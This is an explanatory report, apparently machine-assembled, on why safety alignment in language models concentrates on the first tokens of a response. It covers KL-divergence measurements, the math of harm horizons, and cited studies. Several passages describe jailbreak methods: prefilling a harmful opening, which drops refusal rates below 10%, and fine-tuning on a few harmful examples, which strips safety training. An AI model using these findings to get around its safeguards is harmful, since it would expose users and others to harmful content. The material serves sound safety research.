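# Whether alignment training concentrated on early tokens leaves models unable to recover when a response drifts

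## How a response is generated and what it means for it to drift

A large language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers have found that training models to be helpful and to decline harmful requests can change their behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of a response, a pattern called shallow alignment. Later in the response, such a model behaves much as it did before the training. This matters when a response drifts from what the developers intended, which may happen because a user supplies the opening words, the model slips on its own, or a very long answer wanders. The trained behaviour then has to return partway through the response, and whether it does varies between models.

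A language model takes in text and puts out probabilities. Given the user's request and the prefix, meaning the part of the response already written, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. Nothing in the procedure goes back to change a token once it is in place. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

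$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times \dots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, not on who wrote them. If someone else writes the first twenty tokens of the response, a practice called prefilling, the model computes the twenty-first just as if it had written the first twenty itself.

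In this report, a response drifts when it departs from the behaviour that the developers trained for, and it recovers if it returns to that behaviour before it ends.

### From base model to aligned model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began.

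Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example conversations with good responses. The loss is the sum $-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, with one term for each token of the example, where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before position $t$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between responses, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise

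$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimises the same penalised objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes training the model directly on preference data with a classification-style loss, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

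Current pipelines mix these methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that include some with checkable answers. These three stages took about 9 of the roughly 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-parameter "Think" version. Here, an "aligned model" is one that any such mix has trained to be helpful and to decline harmful requests.

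### KL divergence in a two-token vocabulary

The penalty in RLHF and the usual measurement of shallow alignment rest on the same quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. Suppose that at the first position the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the aligned model 0.9 and 0.1. Then

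$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{aligned}\,\|\,\text{base}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.35 - 0.21 \approx 1.15$$

If at some later position the base model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the aligned model assigns them 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005. Repeating this calculation at every position gives the per-token KL divergence. In the models that made shallow alignment well known, it is high over the first few tokens and low afterwards.

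KL divergence measures the size of a change, not what the change means. Suppose the two tokens were "the" and "a", and training moved their probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence would be about 0.08, sixteen times the figure for the later position above, but the change would have no bearing on safety.

### The extreme case

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe the limiting form of the problem in one line. Let $h$ be a harmful response, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ everything after it. Training sets the probability of the first token to 0 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that first token, at 1:

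$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

The harmful response now has probability 0, so a tester who only asks for it will never see it. But the model's predictions after the first token have not changed, so if somebody supplies $h_1$, the first factor drops out and the model completes the harmful response with certainty. In the two-token vocabulary above, the per-token KL divergence would be $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ at the first position and 0 at every later one.

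Both factors are less extreme in real models, and training has to make many openings unlikely because a real request has many possible harmful answers, but the same pattern holds. If the first factor, the probability of a harmful opening, is 0.001 and the second, the probability of the remaining harmful text given that opening, is 0.9, about one ordinary response in 1,100 is harmful, compared with nine in ten once the opening is in place. What Qi and colleagues call deep alignment would instead keep the probability of the remaining harmful text low after any number of harmful tokens.

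### Three claims that need separate evidence

Accounts of shallow alignment tend to treat three claims as one: the training signal falls mostly on the early tokens, the model's later behaviour stays close to the base model's, and the model cannot recover once a response has gone wrong. In the Princeton news article *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, O'Regan (2025) quotes Qi as saying that if the initial response is bad, "the whole answer will be bad". That is reasonable shorthand for a general reader, but it is a claim about recovery, and the KL profile shows only that later behaviour resembles the base model's.

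**Training on early tokens can also change later behaviour.** A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, uses the same weights at every position. If training could adjust only a single number that raises the score of a refusal token at every position in a response, a training signal from the first position alone could increase that number and make the refusal token more likely at position 200 too.

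In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) defines the harm horizon as the point after which the rest of a response no longer affects whether it counts as harmful. Young proves that positions past this point contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm, and concludes in the main text that they stay at the base model's distribution. That conclusion assumes that each position has its own parameters. In an appendix, Young drops this assumption and reaches the weaker conclusion that, with shared weights, KL divergence at late positions can be above zero. Young writes that the zero gradient describes "where training pressure is applied, not where behavior changes".

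Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, define alignment as shallow when the aligned model matches the training data early in the response and the base model late in the response. They assume the early part and derive the late part for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their proof requires a base model that is almost certain of each next token late in a response, limits on how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and a learning rate small enough that the weights do not move far over the whole of training. The result depends heavily on that last condition. The near-certainty is also an idealisation. Lyu and colleagues present their measurements on two Llama models as support for a weaker version of this assumption, noting that a probability of about 0.5 is already high in open-ended text.

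Evidence is mixed on whether aligned models stay close to their base models at later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that later positions keep the base model's preferences in formatting, punctuation and general wording. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe response becomes after alignment. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 on a log scale with baseline training and 9.0 with a staged method. If the logs are natural, 3.3 is a factor of about 27 per token, so even the baseline models had moved well away from their unaligned versions at these positions. The defence in *ShallowDefend* (2026) makes a model assess the conversation before deciding, and the difference between its aligned and unaligned versions is concentrated around the decision token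 rather than the opening. These results don't show where the gradient fell during training, but they do show that closeness to the base model needs to be checked in each case.

**Base-like behaviour does not entail an inability to recover.** The base model may itself turn back. What matters is the recovery probability, the chance that the model turns back at a given position, given a prefix that has drifted. Suppose a base model's recovery probability is 2% at every token. Over 100 tokens it would turn back at least once in about 87% of cases. At 0.1% per token the figure is under 10%. An aligned model could match either of these base models exactly after its opening, with a late KL divergence of zero in both cases. (A constant rate is probably generous, since a longer harmful passage gives the model more to continue.)

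In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed that a language model can recover from a corrupted prefix without special training. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia text alone, then had it continue from prefixes whose words they had shuffled or drawn at random. It wrote fairly good text after shuffled prefixes, and even after random words its output had basic sentence structure. But the model recovered fluency, which all of its training text reinforced, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a return to refusal after an unsafe opening.

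Young's analysis also predicts that an aligned model can differ from its base model late in a response and still have roughly the same probability of recovering, because the late changes are side effects of training on the early tokens. A high KL divergence late in a response is therefore poor evidence of safety, and Young recommends measuring both KL divergence and recovery probability.

A model may fail to recover from an error even when it is able to. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own response. It defined the gap between the two cases as one minus the ratio of the model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the gap averaged 64.5%. A model with that gap that corrected 80% of the errors in user messages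 would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the ability they seemed to lack.

This result supports only a limited conclusion. When Tsui took errors that models had made and not corrected on their own, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may well have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

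Similarly, models that rarely recover from an unsafe opening by default can often do so with help. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that an unsafe opening of 25 tokens reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. When they inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through the response, most of the well-aligned models refused again more than 95% of the time.

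### Where drift comes from

The product formula helps to separate three sources of drift.

With an imposed opening, someone else fixes the first tokens. The probabilities the model would have given those tokens, however low, no longer count towards the probability of the response, so it can begin with text the model might never have generated. How often this happens depends on who can write into the response. Tsui notes that most closed models do not support prefilling. This prevents users from inserting an opening directly, but they may still be able to elicit a bad one through the request.

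When a response drifts through the model's own error, the bad token was sampled in the ordinary way, at whatever probability the model gave it. The rate of lasting failure is then the chance of the error times the chance that the model doesn't recover. If the model errs in one response out of 10,000 and recovers in one case out of ten, 90 responses in every million stay uncorrected. The model may also lack the knowledge to detect its error, which is rarely the difficulty after a blatantly unsafe opening.

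Gradual drift over a long output can't be traced to a single bad token. Each next-token distribution shifts slightly as the prefix fills with the model's own text. The classic explanation is exposure bias, the mismatch between training on given text and generating from the model's own earlier output. However, He et al. found that the damage did not grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words, which are very short by present standards.

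Someone judging a particular model can start by comparing it with its base model to find what alignment training changed. Anyone can do this for Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues released every checkpoint, but they point out that Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model from Alibaba, has no public base version. The next step is to estimate how errors build up over the lengths at which people will use the model. Recovery then needs a separate test for each source of drift that can occur in that use, because a model that has learned to turn back after an unsafe opening may still drift over ten thousand tokens of ordinary work. Finally, remedies can be compared by how well they fix the failures found in those tests and by how much they reduce usefulness or increase over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests.

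## Measuring which parts of a response alignment training has changed

To find where training changed a model, researchers run the aligned model and its base model over the same text and compare their predictions token by token. They start with a fixed set of prompts, each paired with a complete response. At position 30, both models receive the prompt and the first 29 tokens of the response, and each assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities measures how much the models differ at that position. At position 31, the prefix again comes from the fixed text, regardless of which token either model would have picked. A transformer can score every position in one pass, so the measurement takes little compute. However, it requires both models' full probabilities, which in practice means open weights and a published base version.

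The researchers then average over responses and plot the result by position. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, writes the average at position $k$ as

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $D_k$ is the set of prompt–response pairs that contribute at that position. A response with only 50 tokens has nothing to contribute at position 60, so the right-hand end of such a plot rests on fewer and longer responses than the left.

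### What a refusal phrase does to a base model

The best-known profile comes from a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which used models that are now several generations old. They took the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark and collected harmful answers to them from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then ran Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the aligned version of each over these answers. In both pairs, the two models diverged far more over the first few tokens than later on.

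They also tested whether changing the opening of a response is enough to make a model look safe. On the same benchmark, the aligned Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers therefore started the base model's response with a refusal phrase and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 judged the results.

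| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

With the five-word phrase, the Gemma base model produced harmful responses less often than the aligned Gemma model did without it (2.1%). An apology alone worked less well, presumably because an answer can still follow it.

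Training could therefore take a shortcut and achieve nearly all of the measured safety by making refusal phrases likely at the start of a response and leaving the rest unchanged. The evidence that it did so comes from the KL profile, not this experiment, and Qi and colleagues say only that current models likely use the shortcut. They found a similar pattern when they removed safety by fine-tuning the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples. Its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the fine-tuned model differed from the original most at the first few tokens.

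The newer *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) steers a model by mixing an aligned model's predictions into its own for a set number of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests was 17.5% without intervention and 30.4% with only the method's initial search over candidate openings. Mixing for the first three steps raised it to 92.7%, and going beyond six steps added only about 3.9 points on two benchmarks combined. Refusals were counted by matching set phrases, which usually appear at the start of a response, so the measure favours changes made there. Some of the effect comes from the search. In a separate comparison, the search combined with an *unaligned* helper model raised refusals by roughly 25 to 52 points, and an aligned helper added about 25 more.

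### Tokens that the base model still favours

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B with HEx-PHI prompts in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). The average divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens.

They say the later positions show minimal change, which seems too strong for a divergence of 0.5. If the vocabulary had only two tokens and the base model gave each 50%, the aligned model would have to shift to about 95% and 5% to produce that divergence. The divergence clearly falls over the course of the response, but the two models still differ a good deal where it levels off. The plot also stops at 20 tokens, so it doesn't cover what happens at 200.

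KL divergence compresses a whole vocabulary into one number, so Bach and colleagues also looked at individual tokens. They call a token base-favoured if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does:

$$B_t(x, y_{<t}) = \{v \in V : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\}$$

They counted such tokens in two settings, harmful prompts with an opening meant to bypass refusal and harmless instructions. Over the first three positions, they found about 45 in the harmful setting and 30 in the harmless one, compared with about 35 and 25 from position 15 onwards. The counts evidently cover a shortlist of likely tokens, because the full Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000. The most frequent base-favoured token was an end marker, followed by brackets, line breaks and ellipses. None of the common ones was harmful in itself.

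The paper presents these tokens as signs of incomplete safety learning, but the counts are weak evidence for that. Probabilities sum to one, so when training makes some tokens more likely it must make others less likely, and those others are the base-favoured tokens. A model that training had not changed would have none. The fall from 45 to 35 is therefore what we would expect if the two models become more alike, which the KL profile already shows. The lists of tokens are more useful than the counts because they show how much of the difference is in formatting.

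It is also not entirely clear which models the counts compare. The text lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from the previous release, as the aligned model. If that is accurate, some of the difference comes from the change of release rather than from alignment. The mismatch may be a mistake in the text, because the appendix to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, an earlier version of the same paper, lists matched pairs.

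In a further test, Bach and colleagues lowered the score of each base-favoured token during generation, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The divergence rose to about 10 at the start and stayed near 6 at the end. This rise is expected because the method pushes the output away from the base model at every step. The drop in harmful continuations after a four-token imposed opening, from 47.5% to 0.2%, is more informative. But lowering the scores of base-favoured tokens makes every other token more likely, including those in refusals, so the test doesn't show that the base-favoured tokens caused the failures.

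### Ordinary preferences are also front-loaded

Refusals are an unusual case, because a few words at the start settle what kind of response follows. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, asked whether the same holds for preferences in general. (The lead author is Xuan Qi, not the Xiangyu Qi of the 2024 paper.) They took datasets in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response, cut both responses to the same fraction of their length, and trained reward models on what was left. They then scored the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The results, in per cent, were:

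| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Training on the first 40% of each Skywork response gave an average accuracy of 76.35%, against 75.85% for full responses. This half-point difference is reported without error bars and is best read as no difference. The average also combines large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The paper suggests that truncation removes noise from the data, which could explain the gain in reasoning, but anyone training a chat assistant on the truncated data would have lost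 ten points on the task that matters most to them.

With the Skywork data, accuracy on safety comparisons stayed between 79% and 83% even when the reward model was given only a quarter of each response, as one would expect if the opening usually reveals whether a response is a refusal. With the RLHFlow data, however, safety accuracy fell from 67.3% to 60.8% with the same truncation.

Truncation starts to clearly hurt results when somewhere between 40% and 25% of the response is kept, depending on the data. Qi, Qiu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used the truncated Skywork data to train a language model with DPO. Training on full responses raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model by 3.45 points, and training on the first 40% raised it by 3.40. The gain fell to 2.06 points with the first third and disappeared with the first quarter.

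These fractions cover much more text than the "first few tokens" of the safety results. For example, 40% of a 300-token response is 120 tokens. The experiment closest to testing only the opening kept the first 10% of each UltraFeedback response, and average accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 88% to 70.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so the first tenth carried a little over half of the usable signal. That is a large share for so little text, but much of the signal still came from later parts of the response.

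In preference data, the first tokens tend to show which response is better even when refusal is not at stake. The results on SHP, where people wrote the responses, suggest that this pattern is not specific to model-written text. Models trained on preference data also show a KL profile similar to the one in the safety results. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO differed most from its supervised fine-tuned version at the start of the response. The supervised version had already learned to follow instructions, so the larger difference at the start comes from preference training alone.

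### Choosing the text, the comparison and the measure

A profile depends heavily on the text that the two models read. Fixed harmful responses, as in the 2024 study, test both models after the response has already gone wrong, which is the situation that matters for recovery. But a third model wrote those responses, so they may contain passages that neither of the models under study would produce.

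The alternative is to let one of the two models write the text. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) has the aligned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer each harmful question and then compares its probabilities with the base model's along that answer. This is a sensible way to find the tokens on which a refusal depends, but a poor way to study drift, because by position 30 the prefix is usually a refusal, and the refusal-phrase experiment shows that a base model will mostly continue one. Divergence late in the response will therefore be low for almost any aligned model, even one that behaves badly after a harmful opening.

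The comparison is fairer when the text comes from the unsafe version of the model. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B respond to 500 harmful prompts, then compared its predictions with those of the same model under an added safety instruction. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. The two versions differ only in the instruction, not in their training, so divergence concentrated in early tokens is not by itself a sign of defective training. Fu and colleagues also separated the effect of a token's position from the effect of the token itself. Divergence was higher than position alone would predict at words that open a compliant answer and at formatting marks, such as those for titles and bold text.

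The choice of comparison model can affect the measured change just as much. The defence in *ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment and a decision before its reply. Both the trained defender and an untrained model using the same format differ sharply from the original model from the first token to the end of the response. Comparing only the trained defender with the original model might therefore lead someone to attribute the whole difference to safety training, when most of it could come from the format. Comparing the trained and untrained models under the same format removes that effect.

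The value of KL divergence also depends on its direction. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{aligned}\,\|\,\text{base})$ weights each token by the aligned model's probability, and the reverse weights it by the base model's. If, midway through a harmful response, the base model gives a 0.1% chance to a token that begins a recovery and the aligned model gives it 10%, the first direction yields about 0.37 and the reverse about 0.10. The first is therefore more sensitive to newly learned recovery. If training instead cuts a harmful token from 50% to 0.1%, the first direction yields about 0.69, close to its maximum in this case, while the reverse yields 2.76 and would keep growing if training cut the token further. Most of the profiles above use the first direction. Fu and colleagues use a symmetric version, so their values are not comparable with those of Bach and colleagues.

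A simpler measure, the one used in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, looks only at the token that actually comes next in an unsafe response. If the unaligned model gives that token probability $p_t$ and the aligned model gives it $q_t$, its suppression is

$$\delta_t = \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The researchers average suppression over 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. Unlike KL divergence, suppression has a sign, and a positive value means that training made the token less likely. It also excludes changes elsewhere in the vocabulary, such as a new tendency to use bullet points. However, it doesn't show which tokens became more likely instead.

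### Reading low and high values

Low divergence late in a response has at least three possible explanations. The base model may already have been behaving well at that point, both models may be likely to continue a harmful response, or the response may be past the point where its harmfulness is settled. Only the second is worrying. Lyu and colleagues measured how much probability two Llama base models gave to the actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful responses to the same instructions. In both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. In a refusal, this means that training had little left to correct. In a harmful response, it means that the base model is likely to continue, and low divergence there suggests that the aligned model will too. Plotting the base model's probabilities next to the KL profile makes it possible to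 tell these two cases apart. In the third case, Young's proof shows that late divergence can be irrelevant to safety.

The divergence can also be low even when the models differ greatly in their ability to recover. Suppose the aligned model has a recovery probability of 2% per token and the base model 0.1%, the two rates compared in the previous section. If the models agree on everything else, the divergence between them is only about 0.04 per token, which would look like zero on a plot that starts near 1.8. Recovery depends on small, steady probabilities that are hard to detect in a profile on a linear scale, so it is better to measure the probability of turning back directly.

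High values are also hard to interpret, because much of the divergence may reflect style. *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a model to match a safer "teacher" version, classified the tokens where the two disagreed most. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of them and accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence. Slightly more than half of the divergence therefore came from function words and other differences with no clear bearing on safety. Repeating the measurement on harmless prompts helps test whether style explains a high value. *SAVeR²* reports high, sustained divergence on safety prompts and very low divergence on general prompts, so a change of style alone is unlikely to explain its result.

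A change specific to harmful text does not necessarily make a model recover. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* produced an average late suppression of 9.0, a factor of roughly 8,000 per token if the logs are natural. Yet the three models trained this way still continued with harmful content in 15% to 29% of cases after an imposed opening. Both results can hold because suppression is measured on one particular wording, and training can move nearly all the probability from a token in that wording to another token that continues the answer just as harmfully.

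## Why the training signal falls on the first tokens

During training, the gradient determines how far each weight moves and in which direction. Each position in a response adds to the gradient, and a position that adds almost nothing has little influence on what the model learns. Researchers disagree about why later positions add so little in safety training. The remedy depends on the reason, because a developer can add missing examples to the training text but can't easily change how gradients pass through a transformer.

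### Training rarely visits a harmful prefix

The simplest explanation, given by Qi and colleagues, is that training hardly ever covers situations where the model needs to recover. People don't naturally write responses that begin with harmful instructions and then decline to continue, so the supervised fine-tuning examples contain refusals that follow a harmful request but none that come partway through a harmful response.

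In RLHF, the model being trained writes the responses that the reward model scores, so a response that starts badly could in principle earn a better score by switching to a refusal. But a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely starts badly. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 responses to harmful requests. If half of them open harmfully, training has 50,000 examples of what can follow a harmful opening. If only 0.1% do, it has 100, and if the model switches to a refusal in a tenth of those, the reward model scores only ten recoveries.

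There is good evidence that the training data's coverage is at least part of the cause. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama model on refusals placed after harmful text, its KL divergence from the base model rose sharply at later positions. The architecture was the same and the loss was still next-token prediction, so training could change the model's predictions at later positions once the data included harmful prefixes followed by refusals.

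The argument needs adjusting for DPO, which Qi and colleagues don't discuss at this point. A DPO pair for a harmful request usually has a complete harmful response as the rejected answer, so training does include harmful prefixes. It makes the next harmful token less likely, but it never shows a refusal after a harmful prefix, because the refusal appears only in the preferred answer. Standard DPO produced the roughly 27-fold suppression of late unsafe tokens in the baseline models of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, so it evidently affects late positions. But it gives the model little guidance on what to write instead.

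### Expected harm and the gradient at each position

Young gives a mathematical account of where the signal falls. Fix a request, and let $\text{Harm}(y)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete response. The expected harm after $t$ tokens is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1,\dots,y_t]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the model might continue. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the model's average harm on this request. After the last token, $h_T$ is the actual score. Each token changes the expectation by

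$$\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

This change averages to zero over the model's possible choices of token $t$, because $h_{t-1}$ already accounts for all of them. (A sequence with this property is called a martingale.) Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared change, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$. These values sum to the total variance of harm, so $I_t$ is the share of the uncertainty about harm that token $t$ resolves.

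The gradient of expected harm also depends on the score function, $s_t = \nabla_\theta \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, which is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen token more likely. The derivation has five steps.

1. A standard identity gives $\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)\sum_t s_t]$. In words, training should make each sampled response less likely in proportion to its harm, and the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.
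2. Write harm as its starting value plus all the changes, $\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_j \Delta_j$. Multiplying out gives a term $\Delta_j s_t$ for every pair of positions, plus terms in $h_0 s_t$.
3. Given the prefix, $s_t$ averages to zero, because probabilities must still sum to one after any change in the weights. The terms with $h_0$ and those with $j < t$ therefore vanish, since $h_0$ and $\Delta_j$ are already known when the model draws token $t$.
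4. For $j > t$, the score $s_t$ is already known and $\Delta_j$ averages to zero, so these terms vanish as well.
5. Only $j = t$ remains. Because $h_{t-1}$ is constant given the prefix, $h_t$ can replace $\Delta_t$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(h_t, s_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

A position therefore contributes only if the choice of token there affects the expected harm. If every available token leads to the same expected harm, $h_t$ is constant and so has zero covariance with anything. This is Young's zero-gradient theorem: the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero past the harm horizon, where the remaining tokens can no longer change the score.

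Young also bounds the gradient at positions where harm is nearly settled. If $G_t$ is the contribution to the gradient from position $t$, then $\|G_t\|^2 \le I_t \bar F$, where $I_t$ is the harm information at that position and $\bar F$ limits how strongly the token probabilities respond to changes in the weights. If harm information falls by a factor of 100, the largest possible contribution falls by a factor of 10.

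### A response of two tokens

Suppose a response has only two tokens, and the first is equally likely to comply with a harmful request or refuse it. If the first token fully determines whether the response is harmful, expected harm moves from 0.5 to either 1 or 0. The squared change is 0.25 in both cases, so the first token has harm information of 0.25 and the second has none.

In a case where the second token also matters, a model that complies at the first token continues the harm 90% of the time and turns back 10% of the time, and a response that turns back counts as harmless. Expected harm is then 0.9 after a compliant first token and 0 after a refusal. The second token's harm information is the probability of reaching it with harm still undecided, 0.5, times the variance in harm at that point, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives 0.045.

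| Case | Harm information, first token | Harm information, second token |
|---|---|---|
| First token settles the harm, complies 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second token continues the harm 90% of the time, first complies 50% of the time | 0.2025 | 0.045 |
| Same, after training cuts compliance to 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.00009 |

In the last row, the second token still matters as much as ever once the model has complied, but its training signal has almost disappeared because the model rarely complies. The first token's signal has shrunk too, though by then the model has already learned what it needed to about the first token.

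The table holds the probability of continuing at 90%, but training would change it too. Suppose the model has separate adjustable scores for complying and continuing, and gradient descent reduces expected harm with no penalty term. By the time compliance has fallen 500-fold to 0.1%, continuation has fallen only from 90% to about 71%, which raises recovery from 10% to about 29%. Later tokens can therefore have a real effect on harm and still be badly undertrained.

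### How far "cannot" extends

Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". This conclusion applies to a formal objective, expected harm plus a KL penalty, when harm has a short horizon. That condition is demanding because a language model gives every token some probability, so the gradient is exactly zero only if no continuation can change the harm score. A response that gives one harmful sentence and then declines would have to receive the same harm score as one that goes on for three pages.

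In some cases that is reasonable, for example if the first sentence already gives away a password. But then turning back has no value, so nothing is lost if training doesn't teach it. Recovery is useful only if later tokens can still reduce the harm, and in that case the gradient is small but not zero. In the two-token example, it is small because harmful prefixes are rare, which is the explanation Qi and colleagues give. Young's formula makes that explanation precise, but training can neglect a late position even when I_t there is not zero.

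The example also shows that the formal objective does not always favour shallow alignment. Its exact minimum is the base model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one, where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. With $\lambda = 7$, this model complies at the first token about 9% of the time and then recovers in 99% of those cases. Its expected harm is about 0.07%, the same as for the model in the previous example, which recovers only 29% of the time. An ordinary safety test would give the two models the same score. So where later tokens still affect harm, better optimization could in principle produce recovery without a new objective. Young acknowledges that the analysis describes the end point of optimization, not the path to it, and real training usually stops well short of it.

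In a related result, Young shows that KL divergence at each position is at most of the order of $\lambda^2 I_t$, which would explain why the KL profile follows harm information. But the proof assumes that $\lambda$ is small, so training moves the model only slightly from its base version. Harmful prefixes are still common at that stage, so the result does not cover the loss of signal in the last row of the table.

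**The harm score is usually a reward model's estimate.** Young treats the score as known but notes that a reward model may have a harm horizon of its own. In truncation experiments by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reward models trained on the first half of each response often did as well as those trained on whole responses, which suggests that this could happen. If a reward model's score depends mostly on the opening, a response that recovers later will score little better than one that doesn't, even when the recovery prevents real harm.

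The gradient past the harm horizon is zero only on average. A simple form of reinforcement learning multiplies the score of the whole response by $s_t$ at every token, so single updates past the horizon are not zero and cancel only over many samples. The zero-gradient theorem does not describe DPO's updates, although Young's introduction groups DPO with RLHF and the two share an optimum under ideal conditions. DPO's gradient, which Lyu and colleagues write out, applies the same factor to every token in a pair, whether or not the harm was already settled.

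When positions share weights, the weight change depends on the sum of the gradients from all positions, so training can also change late predictions and raise the KL divergence there above zero. Young proves that this change past the horizon has zero covariance with expected harm, and therefore predicts that the aligned model will be about as likely as the base model to recover once a response has drifted.

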